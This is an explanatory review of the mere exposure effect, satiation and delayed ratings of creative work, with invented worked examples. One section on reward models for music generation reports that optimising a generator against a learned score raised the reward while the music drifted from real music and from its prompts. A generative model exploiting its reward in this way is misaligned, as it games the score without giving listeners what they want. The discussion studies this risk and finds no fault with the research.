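# Immediate and delayed ratings as a test of whether liking for creative work is inflated by exposure

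## What is an exposure-inflated rating, and why compare ratings over time?

People tend to like a song, picture or text more after encountering it several times, and to prefer things that are easy to take in. A high rating may therefore come from the circumstances in which the rater encountered the work rather than from the work itself. This matters to anyone who uses ratings to rank or recommend creative work, or to train a model to generate it.

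Suppose a listener finds a new song, plays it five times in one day and then rates it 8 out of 10. The 8 may reflect a liking that will still be there next month. It may include a point or so that almost any song would have gained from five plays. Or the listener may already have begun to tire of the song by the fifth play, and would give it a 9 after a week's rest. We can't tell which from a single rating, so the natural remedy is to ask again later. An *immediate rating* is one that the listener gives in the same session as the last play. A *delayed rating* is one that the listener gives after a set interval with no planned contact with the song, which is normally played again for the rating.

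Asking listeners to predict how their liking will change is a poor substitute for comparing their ratings over time. In *Desire over Time*, Redden (2015) describes an experiment in which people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less by the end, but they liked it more.

### What repeated contact does to liking

The *mere exposure effect* is the rise in liking that follows repeated contact with a thing, without any reward or new information. The social psychologist Robert Zajonc (1968) proposed in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* that repeated exposure is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude towards an object. He used "mere exposure" to mean a condition that just makes the object accessible to perception.

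In one of Zajonc's experiments, 72 people saw and pronounced nonsense words that the experimenter told them were Turkish. Each word appeared 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, for about two seconds each time. Immediately afterwards, the participants guessed whether each word meant something bad or good, on a scale from 0 to 6. Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. The average rose from 2.67 to 3.78 for Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and from 2.79 to 3.61 for yearbook photographs of men, which people rated by how much they might like the person. Each item was shown at every frequency across different participants, so a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself.

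The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raises ratings about as much as going from ten to twenty, and the Saturday listener's fifth play adds less than the second did. Zajonc used the same pattern to explain why other researchers had found no effect from repeating ordinary English words. Ten more showings would add very little for someone who has already come across a word a thousand times.

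In a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph, Robert Bornstein estimated the overall effect as a correlation of r = 0.26. With equal numbers of exposed and unexposed raters, that is a difference of about half a standard deviation. An effect of this moderate size can change the ranking of works of similar quality, but it won't make most people love a song they dislike.

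*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person perceives or understands something. Repetition, symmetry and a clear contrast between figure and ground all increase it. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, argue that ease feels good and that people take that feeling as their response to the work. This is one of several competing explanations of the mere exposure effect. They also distinguish aesthetic pleasure from aesthetic value, since a work can have either without the other. A liking rating concerns pleasure, whether the rater gives it immediately or later.

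*Satiation*, the opposite effect, is a drop in liking caused by too much recent contact, and it usually wears off with rest. Redden cites a finding that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation. Liking for music may recover more slowly. Listeners who had heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times showed little recovery even three weeks later.

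If exposure first raises liking and satiation later lowers it, a graph of liking against the number of exposures forms an *inverted U*. The evidence for this curve is good for pictures but less settled for music. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found the shape for visual material but not for sounds. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, judged 50 of 57 music studies compatible with it. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Chmiel and Schubert also counted studies that showed only a segment of the curve, and some of their studies concerned complexity instead of familiarity. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) reports the result stated in its title.

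Records from a streaming service are closer to the Saturday listener's case. In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) studied about 52,000 users of Deezer and 13,700 tracks released in August 2022, and counted a play as a real listen when the user stayed for more than 80% of the track. About 62% of first encounters were real listens. This share rose and later fell for tracks that a user encountered 17 to 50 times in total, but only fell for those encountered 5 to 16 times, so a fifth play could come while interest is rising or while it is falling. However, these users chose their own exposures, and people replay what they already like, so the curves show how interest changed over the life of a song without isolating the effect of repetition.

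Researchers on satiation and researchers on mere exposure start from opposite generalisations. Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, write that repeated exposure typically reduces enjoyment, which is nearly the reverse of Zajonc's hypothesis. The material probably explains part of the difference. Zajonc's words, characters and faces were new to the participants and began slightly below neutral, whereas liking for a favourite chorus has little room to rise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, suggest that the timing of ratings also contributes, because mere exposure experiments usually show everything first and collect ratings afterwards, while studies of aesthetic fatigue collect judgments throughout the repetitions. In their own experiment, 40 people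 judged 40 photographs of buildings twice in one session, and the share they called beautiful did not change significantly. One repetition is too few to settle the matter, but their suggestion is a reason to treat the timing of a rating as part of what it measures.

### Why a lift in ratings matters for training

Ratings have acquired a further use since Zajonc's time, because developers now train generative systems on them. A *reward model* is a model that learns from human ratings or choices to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train a generative model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the general method. A recent musical example comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, who trained a reward model on about 17,500 pairs of clips from four collections of human judgments. It gives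 each clip a score s, and the predicted chance that listeners prefer clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the listeners' choices as well as they can. The reasons for those choices do not enter the formula. Suppose that familiarity or ease wins extra votes for clips with a stock chord sequence. The score of such clips goes up, and a generator that developers train to earn high scores will produce more stock chord sequences, whether or not anyone would want to hear them again next month.

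When Kim and colleagues optimised the output of one music generator for their reward, the reward rose, but the clips became less similar to a reference collection of real music and matched their text prompts less well. This shows that optimisation can exploit a learned score, though the experiment did not test for exposure effects. A lift from exposure would be especially hard to notice because it is present in the human judgments themselves. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) notes that the public votes from Music Arena, a site where users compare two generated clips, have only one overall preference label per pair. Such a label does not show how much of the preference was a temporary lift.

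Adding human listeners at the end only partly helps. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) included a listening test because automatic evaluators can be gamed. Listeners heard two 30-second clips for the same caption and chose the one they preferred. This can catch a generator that fools the evaluator but makes music nobody likes, though not one whose music people like only briefly. Because the clips are new to the listeners, ease probably inflates liking in these tests more than repeated contact does. Repeated contact matters more when people rate works they have already replayed, as the Saturday listener did.

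### The simple test and its two assumptions

In the simplest form of the comparison, people encounter a work several times and give an immediate rating, then give a delayed rating some days or weeks later. This comparison counts the first rating as inflated if liking has fallen and as appreciation if it has held.

*Exposure-inflated preference* describes the first outcome, in which liking rises because of earlier exposures and falls back when their temporary effects have passed. *Durable appreciation* is stricter than the second outcome because it requires liking to persist after a long delay and also to exceed what the same exposure produces for ordinary works.

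The simple test assumes that the lift from exposure fades with time. This may be wrong, because Bornstein found in a meta-analysis that a delay between exposure and rating tends to make the effect stronger. If the lift lasts or grows, a rating that has not dropped after three weeks may still be largely due to exposure.

The simple test also assumes that nothing else changes between the two ratings. Yet satiation may fade, the listener may hear the song in a shop, and an 8 may come to mean something different to them. Suppose the Saturday listener gives another 8 three weeks later. The rating may have lost a point as the temporary lift faded and regained it as the listener recovered from hearing the song too often, but the simple test would count the unchanged 8 as appreciation.

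### Exposure gain

A better quantity to follow is the *exposure gain*: the mean liking of a work among people with earlier exposures, minus the mean liking among comparable people who are meeting it for the first time. In symbols,

E(d) = L(exposed, delay d) − L(first contact),

where L is mean liking and d is the time between the last exposure and the rating. Zajonc's nonsense words give a simple case, with ratings of goodness in place of liking. Right after 25 exposures the gain was 3.61 − 2.56 = 1.05 points on the scale from 0 to 6.

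An early study by Abraham Maslow, which Zajonc retells, came close to measuring the gain after a delay. In 1937 Maslow showed a group 15 paintings by great masters on four successive days. Six days later the group saw them again, mixed with 15 unfamiliar paintings by the same artists, and liked the familiar ones better. The study compared matched paintings rather than matched people, and Zajonc thought the early experiments as a group were too loosely run to be compelling. His monograph left several questions for further work, including whether exposure effects are stable.

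The first-contact ratings have to come from other people because a person can encounter a work for the first time only once, and rating it beforehand is itself an exposure. Zajonc raised this problem with a 1960 experiment in which participants rated nonsense words before and after a series of showings. Ratings seemed to fall for words shown only once in the series, and Zajonc suspected that the before-and-after procedure had caused the drop. Comparing words shown different numbers of times, with no rating beforehand, avoided the problem.

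Under this definition of the gain, raw ratings can fall without E falling. The invented ratings below use a scale from 1 to 10. The first row gives the ratings on the day of exposure, and the others give three possible results three weeks later.

| Time of rating | Exposed listeners | First-contact listeners | Exposure gain E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 8.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Three weeks later, result A | 7.3 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
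| Three weeks later, result B | 7.3 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Three weeks later, result C | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

In result A, the exposed listeners' ratings have dropped by 0.7, but so have the ratings of people who had never heard the song before. Something has lowered everyone's ratings, and the gain from exposure is unchanged. This could easily happen, since rating scales drift between sessions and between individuals. Kim and colleagues give this drift as a reason for preferring paired choices to absolute scores. In result B, the raw rating falls by the same amount while the gain grows by a third. The simple test would indicate inflation in both results. In result C, it would indicate appreciation because the raw rating has not changed, even though two thirds of the gain has disappeared.

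This depends on measuring first contact on the same date as the delayed rating. If an analyst collects first-contact ratings only on the day of exposure and subtracts that fixed 6.8 from every later score, E falls by exactly as much as the raw rating does. Each delayed session therefore needs its own group of new listeners.

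## Why does exposure raise liking, and what does each explanation predict after a delay?

Whether the exposure gain E should shrink, hold steady or grow over three weeks depends on what produced it. Psychologists have proposed at least five explanations of the mere exposure effect, and each implies a different course over time. Most of the experiments behind them collected ratings within a single session, so the predictions here for an hour, a week and a month are inferred from the proposed mechanisms. In several places, the mechanism isn't specific enough to give a clear prediction.

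### Ease mistaken for liking

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino explained the effect as a mistake about where a feeling comes from, an account known as *fluency misattribution*. Hearing a song several times makes it easier to take in the next time. The listener notices this ease, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, and looks for a reason. When asked how much they like the song, they take the ease as a sign of liking and rate the song higher. A listener who remembers the earlier plays can attribute the ease to them and discount it, so the rating rises less or not at all.

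In two experiments, Bornstein and D'Agostino had found that exposure raised liking more when shapes and photographs appeared for 5 milliseconds, too briefly to recognise, than when they appeared for 500. According to a grant summary for the model on Grantome, a database of research grants, no existing model could explain this pattern. Discounting could explain it, because people can't discount exposures they didn't notice.

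With a delay, two kinds of forgetting pull in opposite directions. Let F(d) be the ease that remains after a delay d, and R(d) the share of it that the listener discounts because they recognise the song. The gain is then proportional to

F(d) × [1 − R(d)].

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 1.0 after an hour, 0.8 after a week and 0.4 after a month, while R falls from 0.9 to 0.4 to 0.1. The gain goes from 0.10 to 0.48 and then to 0.36. It grows during the first week because the listener forgets the source of the ease faster than the ease wears off, which would make the delayed rating more inflated than the immediate one. But the account doesn't specify how quickly F or R falls. Someone who has played a song five times in a day will probably still recognise it a month later, so R stays high and the gain stays small. The gain is more likely to rise for music that people half heard in a shop.

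There is evidence against the idea that recognition reduces the effect. Grimes and Stafford (2012), in *Memory enhances the mere exposure effect*, put unfamiliar brand logos in the corner of the slides for three psychology lectures, so that each logo appeared nine times. Three days after the last exposure, 230 students chose between each of these logos and a new one. They preferred the old logo about 60% of the time, and were more likely to prefer it if they recognised it, which is the opposite of what discounting implies. However, the experimenters did not control which logos students recognised, so some students may have thought they remembered a logo because they liked it. Students also tended to prefer new logos that they wrongly but confidently "recognised", which could be because feeling that they recognised a logo made them like it, or because liking it made them feel that they recognised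 it.

Grimes and Stafford also question whether exposure has a stronger effect when people are unaware of it. The evidence for this came mainly from nine studies in Bornstein's meta-analysis, which compared them with more than 200 others. Bornstein himself first suggested that the effect was stronger because images people can't consciously see don't bore them. Chenier tested the misattribution account in a dissertation chapter and reported finding no evidence for it.

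### Ease as a pleasure in itself

Winkielman and Cacioppo, in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face* (2001), proposed a simpler explanation, known as *hedonic fluency*. Ease of processing is itself pleasant, perhaps because it indicates that recognition is going well, and the listener attributes the pleasure to the song.

To test this, they recorded faint activity in the facial muscles of 16 students looking at drawings of everyday objects. An outline flashed up before each drawing, too briefly to notice, and a matching outline made the drawing easier to recognise. Half of the students rated their positive reactions. For them, matching outlines increased activity in the muscle used for smiling and raised the mean rating from 2.19 to 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 4. The other half rated their negative reactions, and these ratings did not change. If ease were neutral, and people merely attached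 it to whatever the question asked about, the negative ratings should have risen too.

Eight people per group is very few, but a larger experiment found the same asymmetry. In *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007) showed a banner advertisement to students who were busy reading an article. Positive reactions to it averaged 3.91 out of 9 among students who had never seen it and 5.11 among those who had seen it 20 times, while negative reactions stayed level. Students also identified the advertisement faster after repeated exposure, but this objective measure of ease did not statistically account for the rise in liking.

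The smiling response in Winkielman and Cacioppo's study was detectable only in the first two seconds after the picture. Such a brief pleasure can't last until a delayed rating, but the ease of processing can, and it produces the pleasure again when the song is replayed. The gain in liking should therefore be close to its largest after an hour, smaller after a week and smaller still after a month. The account doesn't specify how fast the gain declines, and in its basic form it gives no reason for the gain to grow. However, Reber and colleagues argue that ease has a particularly strong effect when it is surprising and its source is unknown. A song that seems oddly easy to follow a month later might then benefit more than one the listener has just played.

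Experimenters have tried to separate the two ease-based accounts by suggesting another possible cause for people's reactions. In a second experiment by Fang and colleagues, 304 students heard soft music through headphones while they read, and the advertisement appeared either five times or never. With no special instructions, exposure raised its mean rating from 4.75 to 5.92. The difference vanished when the experimenters told students that the music might make things easier to process and asked them to ignore that ease. It also vanished when they told students to ignore any feelings the music might cause. A general warning about the music made little difference, so greater caution alone doesn't explain these results. Fang and colleagues conclude that ease produces a good feeling, which then affects how people interpret the ease.

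An earlier experiment by Winkielman and Fazendeiro, which Reber and colleagues describe, agrees only in part. Participants who blamed the music for their feelings no longer liked the easier pictures more, but those who blamed it for the ease still did. The results may differ from the other experiment's because this one used related words, not repetition, to make pictures easier to recognise. Feelings mattered in both experiments, which counts against explaining the effect by a purely neutral sense of ease. Both also show that people can correct for the increase in liking while rating. Anything that makes listeners distrust their first reaction could therefore reduce the measured increase, whatever the delay.

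The exposure effect also depends on the other items being rated. Addante and Leynes (2016), in *Neurophysiological evidence that perceptions of fluency produce mere exposure effects*, found that people preferred products they had seen before when all the test images were equally clear. When clarity varied at random, people preferred the clear images and the exposure effect disappeared. If a delayed session mixes polished and muffled recordings, the ratings could show no gain from exposure even though the familiar recordings are still easier to process.

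### Learned safety

In *Mere Exposure* (2001), Zajonc attributes the effect to classical conditioning rather than ease of processing. Just as a dog comes to associate a bell with food, people come to associate a repeated object with nothing bad happening. A new object makes people slightly wary, each harmless encounter reduces the wariness, and the object eventually becomes a signal of safety.

Of the five accounts, this one predicts the least change in liking over time. The song should be about as reassuring after a week or a month as after an hour, unless something unpleasant has happened while it was playing. People may slowly forget the reassuring association, but the account doesn't specify how quickly, and it gives no reason for liking to rise later. Almost any song should also gain from harmless repetition, so a gain that lasts for months could be real without showing that the song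 has special merit. Durable appreciation therefore requires a larger gain than comparison works show.

Zajonc reports that the good feeling from repetition can attach to similar things and even to unrelated ones. If so, the Saturday listener may also rate new songs higher for a short time after exposure. An analyst who compared the familiar song with a new one rated by the same listener would then underestimate the immediate gain, and the gain would appear to grow once the good mood had passed. Comparing against first-contact ratings from other people avoids this problem.

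A pleasant pop song may not provoke much wariness to begin with, so the account seems better suited to strange sounds, or to the unfamiliar words and faces in Zajonc's early experiments, than to a song in a style the listener already knows.

### Learning against satiation

The *two-factor account* combines a process that raises liking with one that lowers it. In psychologist Daniel Berlyne's 1970 version, repeated contact first makes a novel thing less unsettling and then makes it tedious. In David Stang's version, learning raises liking and satiation lowers it. A listener enjoys a tune more as they get to know it and remember what comes next, but satiation builds with each play. *Learning mediates the exposure-attraction relationship* (Stang, Faranda and Tantillo, 1977) found that pleasantness and recall rose together with exposure, as this version requires.

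The immediate rating reflects the balance between the two processes, and a delay changes that balance because they fade at different speeds. The listener may remember the tune long after the satiation has worn off. After five plays in one day, the gain in liking may be small or even negative an hour later. It should be larger after a week, when the listener has recovered but still knows the song. After a month, the gain depends on how much the listener has forgotten. If the plays had been spread over five weeks, little satiation would have built up, so the gain could only hold steady or decline during the delay.

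So the same delay can raise the gain under one schedule of exposures and lower it under another. The account may be too flexible, because a researcher who measures only liking can explain almost any curve afterwards by choosing suitable speeds for the two processes. The account becomes testable when the researcher also varies the spacing of the exposures or measures boredom and memory separately.

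### Standing out from other works

Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) offer the newest of the five explanations in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*. They argue that repetition makes a thing stand out from its competitors, and that people like things that stand out. Liking would then depend on *relative exposure*, which is how often a person has met the work compared with the others around it.

Mrkva and Van Boven compared ratings from earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, these characters averaged 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow had appeared three times, 0.20 when the others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others had appeared 243 times. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own experiment, which varied absolute and relative exposure separately. Images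 that people saw nine times were better liked when the other images appeared less often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. These results are hard to reconcile with accounts in which nine exposures produce a fixed amount of ease or safety.

Under this account, the number of days since the last play doesn't directly affect liking. A song played on repeat for a day probably still stands out an hour later. After a week or a month, the outcome depends on what else the listener has heard. The gain in liking should shrink if they play hundreds of tracks a week, because the song soon becomes one among many, but it could last if they have barely listened to music since. The other songs in the rating session matter too, because they also compete for attention.

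Salience also makes opinions more extreme, which adds to the gain in liking for a song the listener already likes. If they dislike the song, this effect counteracts the gain, so the rating could rise or fall as the song becomes less salient.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives the expected size of the exposure gain for a song that the listener basically likes.

| Account | After an hour | After a week | After a month | What it leaves open |
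|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency misattribution | Small if the listener remembers the plays | Larger if they have forgotten the plays but the ease remains; otherwise small | Shrinking as the ease fades | How fast recognition and ease fade |
| Hedonic fluency | Near its largest | Smaller | Smaller still, or gone | How fast ease fades; whether surprise adds to the pleasure |
| Learned safety | Full | About the same | About the same, barring bad experiences | Whether the association weakens with time |
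| Two-factor | Small or negative after many plays close together; otherwise near its largest | Larger after recovery; otherwise steady or smaller | Depends on how much the listener has forgotten | The speeds of recovery and forgetting |
| Salience | Large if the song stood out | Depends on other listening | Depends on other listening | Any effect of time itself |

If the gain is larger after a week, the cause could be misattribution or recovery from satiation. Asking listeners what they remember could help to distinguish the two. Misattribution predicts growth mainly among people who no longer recognise the song, while recovery from satiation predicts growth even among people who remember every play, provided the plays came close together. A decline could likewise come from fading ease of processing or from competition from other songs. These explanations are compatible, because a listener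 may be forgetting, recovering from satiation and hearing other music during the same week.

### Does exposure change liking or only reports of it?

According to some versions of the misattribution account, exposure changes the ratings people give when asked, but not how much they like a thing. A listener might then rate a song highly without wanting to hear it again any more than before. Researchers have tested this with *implicit measures*, where they infer liking from how quickly or in what way people respond during another task.

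*Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, by Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, has the largest sample, with 3,623 people across three online experiments. Participants saw invented words or food brands up to 12 times, for one second each time. Some then took an Implicit Association Test, in which they sorted words as quickly as possible with two keys. People tend to respond faster when a word they like shares a key with words such as "wonderful". Others briefly saw a brand just before an unfamiliar Chinese character and judged whether the character was pleasant. People tend to judge the character more favorably when they like the brand.

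Exposure shifted scores on the sorting test by 0.15 to 0.18 of a standard deviation and raised the share of "pleasant" judgments by about one percentage point. The sorting test showed an effect even when it came before any request for a rating, so the effect did not require people to report an opinion first. A third task, which measured how quickly people classified good and bad words after seeing one of the invented words, showed no effect. This null result is weaker evidence because the task was much less reliable, with a split-half reliability of 0.43 against about 0.87 for the sorting test.

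These results make it unlikely that exposure changes only what people report, and the facial responses that Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded support the same conclusion. But the changes are small, and neither method measures liking alone. Differences in salience can also affect the sorting test, as Van Dessel and colleagues acknowledge, so a word that merely stood out more after 12 showings might produce some of the same pattern.

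The implicit effects were reliable mainly among participants who correctly remembered which item had appeared more often. Van Dessel and colleagues suggest that people may draw a conclusion from frequency, for example that something they have met often without harm is probably good. If so, the gain in liking should shrink as people forget how often they met the work, whereas under misattribution forgetting allows the gain to grow. This is weaker evidence for the role of memory than it first seems, because far fewer people misremembered, and across the three experiments those who thought the items had appeared equally often did not differ clearly from those who remembered correctly.

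All of these measurements came in the same session as the exposures, so they don't directly show how long the change lasts. A real change in liking can be brief, and a bias that affects only reports can last as long as the ease of processing that causes it. Evidence that exposure changes real liking therefore doesn't establish whether the gain lasts, which has to be measured over time.

### An invented example with three components

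A simple formula shows how several of these processes could combine. The numbers are invented for the purpose and do not come from any experiment. Let t be the number of days since the last exposure, and let the gain in points on a scale from 1 to 10 be

E(t) = 0.8e^(−t/14) − 0.6e^(−t/2) + 0.1.

The first term is a temporary lift, such as one from ease, that halves about every ten days. The second is satiation, which halves about every day and a half. The final 0.1 is a gain that does not fade, which learned safety might produce. The formula assumes the three effects add up, though the real processes might interact.

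| Time since last exposure | Temporary lift | Satiation | Lasting gain | Exposure gain E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| One day | 0.74 | −0.36 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| One week | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| One month | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Three months | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The gain climbs to about 0.62 just before the fourth day and then falls. It nearly doubles between day 0 and day 7, from 0.30 to 0.57, entirely because satiation wears off. The positive effect of exposure weakens over that week as its temporary part drops from 0.80 to 0.49, and less than a fifth of the gain on day 7 is permanent. Someone who compared only day 0 with day 7 might wrongly conclude that people were coming to appreciate the song more deeply.

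More listeners would not solve the problem, because quite different curves can pass through the same two points. Take a second invented song, with

E(t) = 0.58 − 0.28e^(−t/2).

This song has a lasting gain of 0.58 and satiation that wears off, but no temporary lift. Like the first song, it shows a gain of 0.30 immediately and 0.57 after a week. After a month, its gain is 0.58, while the first song's has dropped to 0.19.

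Choosing a single later date doesn't solve the problem either. The first song's gain falls back to 0.30 on about day 19, so comparing day 0 with day 19 would show no change. A researcher could easily conclude that all 0.30 points will last, when only 0.10 will.

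## Does the exposure effect shrink or grow when the rating is delayed?

Laboratory experiments more often suggest that the exposure effect grows with delay than that it shrinks, but few of them varied the delay alone. David Stang, whose version of the two-factor account sets learning against satiation, noticed this problem in the early 1970s while reviewing the first wave of research on mere exposure. Experimenters usually asked for ratings immediately when they had repeated an item in quick succession, and later when they had spread the repetitions out.

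In *massed exposure*, repetitions follow one another directly or nearly so, while in *spaced exposure*, time or other items come between them. Maslow's experiment with the paintings used spaced exposure and a delayed rating. If an experiment like Maslow's finds a larger exposure gain than one with massed exposure and immediate ratings, the cause could be the spacing, the delay or both.

The invented gains below show why more experiments of the same two types would not help.

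| What produces the larger gain | Massed, rated at once | Massed, rated later | Spaced, rated at once | Spaced, rated later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spacing only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one is enough | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Only the middle columns distinguish the explanations, because the first and last columns are the same in every row. Early experimenters mostly used the combinations in the first and last columns. Recovery from satiation would produce something like the third row, because a rest can come either between the repetitions or before the rating.

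### Experiments that varied the delay

Stang and a colleague ran four experiments with 161 people in all, using a computer to show the items at various frequencies and collect immediate ratings. Liking did not rise steadily with exposure. Immediate ratings may have hidden a gain, but the experiments couldn't show that without a delayed group. Immediate ratings don't always hide a gain, since Zajonc's participants also judged the nonsense words straight away and their ratings rose. Zajonc had mixed the words together, so other words usually came between two showings of the same one.

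Stang's 1975 follow-up varied the delay itself, but participants were trying to learn the material, which limits how far Stang's results from that year apply to casual listening. Kirby (2014) reports in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* that Stang told participants in one experiment that they were taking part in a study of verbal learning, and in two others gave them five minutes to study a sheet of items. Someone who half hears a song in a shop may remember much less of it by the time of a delayed rating.

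Two years later, Stang and colleagues noted that earlier research seemed to show that exposure affects ratings only after some delay, and they tested this. They showed 36 undergraduates nonsense syllables at various frequencies. In one condition, students rated the syllables for pleasantness immediately. In the other two, they rated them after a delay filled with mental activity meant either to help or to prevent rehearsal of the syllables. Rated pleasantness rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of exposures in all three conditions, and neither the delay nor the type of activity made a significant difference.

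This is good evidence that an exposure effect doesn't require a delay, but much weaker evidence that a delay can't strengthen the effect. If the three groups were equal, each had 12 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The study would probably have missed a moderate increase in the effect after a delay. Stang and colleagues were right to conclude only that a delay "may not always be needed".

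Ratings also rose in a straight line with frequency. If people had grown tired of the syllables they saw most often, the ratings should have levelled off or dropped at the highest frequencies. So there may have been little satiation for a delay to relieve. On the two-factor account, waiting should then make little difference, so the result can't show how a delay affects liking for a song that someone has played too often.

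### Massed and spaced exposure

In *When twice is better than once*, Palumbo, Di Domenico and colleagues (2021) compared massed and spaced repetition within one session. They asked 27 younger and 27 older adults to rate how much they liked nonsense words, from 1 to 9. Twelve words appeared once, twelve appeared twice in a row, and twelve appeared twice with six other words in between. Participants rated repeated words both times. The researchers measured the exposure effect as the share of repeated words rated higher the second time.

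That share was 50% for the spaced words and 4% for the massed ones. A second experiment, with photographs of unfamiliar faces and 54 new participants, produced nearly the same result, 55% and 3%. Older and younger people showed the same pattern in both experiments.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of spacing. Someone who has just given a word a 5 and sees it again one second later will most likely say 5 again. Half a minute later, after six other words, they may have forgotten the 5 and have to judge afresh, and the new rating will often differ even if their liking hasn't changed. If ratings stayed the same for 10% of words and were otherwise equally likely to go up or down, 45% would rise with no change in average liking. Palumbo and colleagues reported how many ratings rose but not how many fell, so their measure can't distinguish a real increase in liking from this random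 variation. Mean ratings, or a comparison with words that people were seeing for the first time, would have done so.

Like Reber and colleagues' argument, their explanation relies on surprise. People expect a word to be easy to read when it is repeated immediately, but not when it is repeated after several other words.

The experiment also does not separate spacing from delay. Each item appeared for 3 seconds, with a 1-second pause before the next one, so a massed item returned after 1 second and a spaced item after about 25. People gave the second rating at the second showing, after only one earlier exposure, so the gap between exposures was also the delay before the rating. One could equally describe the result as a difference between ratings made 1 second and about 25 seconds after an exposure. Separating spacing from delay requires at least two earlier exposures, so that an experimenter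 can change the gap between them while keeping the time before the rating fixed.

Spacing sessions further apart may protect liking against satiation, but it does not always increase liking. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) presented odours to the same people in several sessions spaced over time and collected ratings of pleasantness, intensity and familiarity. All of the odours became more familiar. Those that were initially neutral or mildly pleasant also became more pleasant, while pleasantness ratings of the very pleasant and the unpleasant ones stayed about the same.

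### Recovery from satiation

Stang's spice experiment, also from 1975, shows most clearly how a week's rest can affect ratings. Ten people tasted 15 spices ten times each and rated how pleasant they were. The ratings fell over the tastings. A week later they had returned to their starting level, and when the tastings resumed they fell faster than before.

The rating rose over that week because people recovered from satiation, not because they came to appreciate the spice more. If the rating of a newly encountered spice would have stayed the same over that week, the exposure gain went from negative to about zero.

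The faster second decline shows that the recovery was incomplete, even though people gave the spices their original ratings again. Similarly, in *habituation*, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, the response returns after a rest but often weakens more quickly the next time. A single delayed rating of creative work can therefore miss some of the effects of overexposure. For example, the Saturday listener might enjoy a song as much as ever after a week without it, but be sick of it two plays later.

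Ten people is a small sample, and 150 tastings could dull the palate as well as bore the taster, so the size and speed of the recovery may be specific to spices. Liking for the favourite choruses that Redden mentions recovered more slowly, so a week is not a general recovery time. Recovery probably depends on the number of days, how strong the satiation was and how much of it the person remembers.

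The spice and nonsense-syllable experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Repetition made the spices less pleasant, and a rest reversed that decline. The syllables became more pleasant across the whole range of repetitions, so there was no visible decline for a rest to reverse. If the exposure effect grows after a delay mainly because people recover from satiation, the growth should be largest for massed exposure and for the items people have met most often. A researcher could test this by checking whether a delay raises ratings more after 25 exposures than after five. An equal rise at every frequency would suggest a different cause.

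### What the meta-analyses can say about delay

Bornstein's meta-analysis is the main support for the claim that a delay strengthens the exposure effect. It has far more data than any of the experiments above, but it mostly compares immediate and delayed ratings from different experiments. Bornstein found that the size of the effect also varied with the type and complexity of the material, the order of presentation, the length and number of exposures, whether participants recognised the items, and participants' age. If experiments with delayed ratings also tended to use different materials or schedules, the apparent effect of delay would include the effects of those differences.

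An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose that experiments with mixed items produce a correlation of 0.30 between exposure and liking, that experiments with items repeated in a row produce 0.10, and that delay makes no difference. If 80% of the delayed experiments and 20% of the immediate ones used mixed items, the average correlations would be 0.26 for delayed ratings and 0.14 for immediate ones. Delay would appear to almost double the effect, even though it had no influence. Stang noticed this problem, and collecting more experiments designed the same way does not remove it. Bornstein's finding is a good reason not to assume that exposure effects fade, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much a delay adds.

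Montoya and colleagues also compared ratings given after all the items had appeared with ratings given at other points in the procedure. They found the inverted U when people rated everything at the end. This finding concerns the order of events in an experiment and doesn't show what happens over a week. In a five-minute session, a rating given after all the items may follow an item's last showing by a few seconds or a few minutes.

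If liking rises and then falls with repetition, an experiment that stops at five exposures may start the delay before the peak, while one that stops at 50 may start it after. Liking could then fall during the delay in the first experiment as the lift from exposure fades, and rise in the second as satiation wears off, even with the same material and the same delay. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U both when experimenters repeated a single item in a row and when they mixed items together, so mixing does not seem to prevent the eventual decline.

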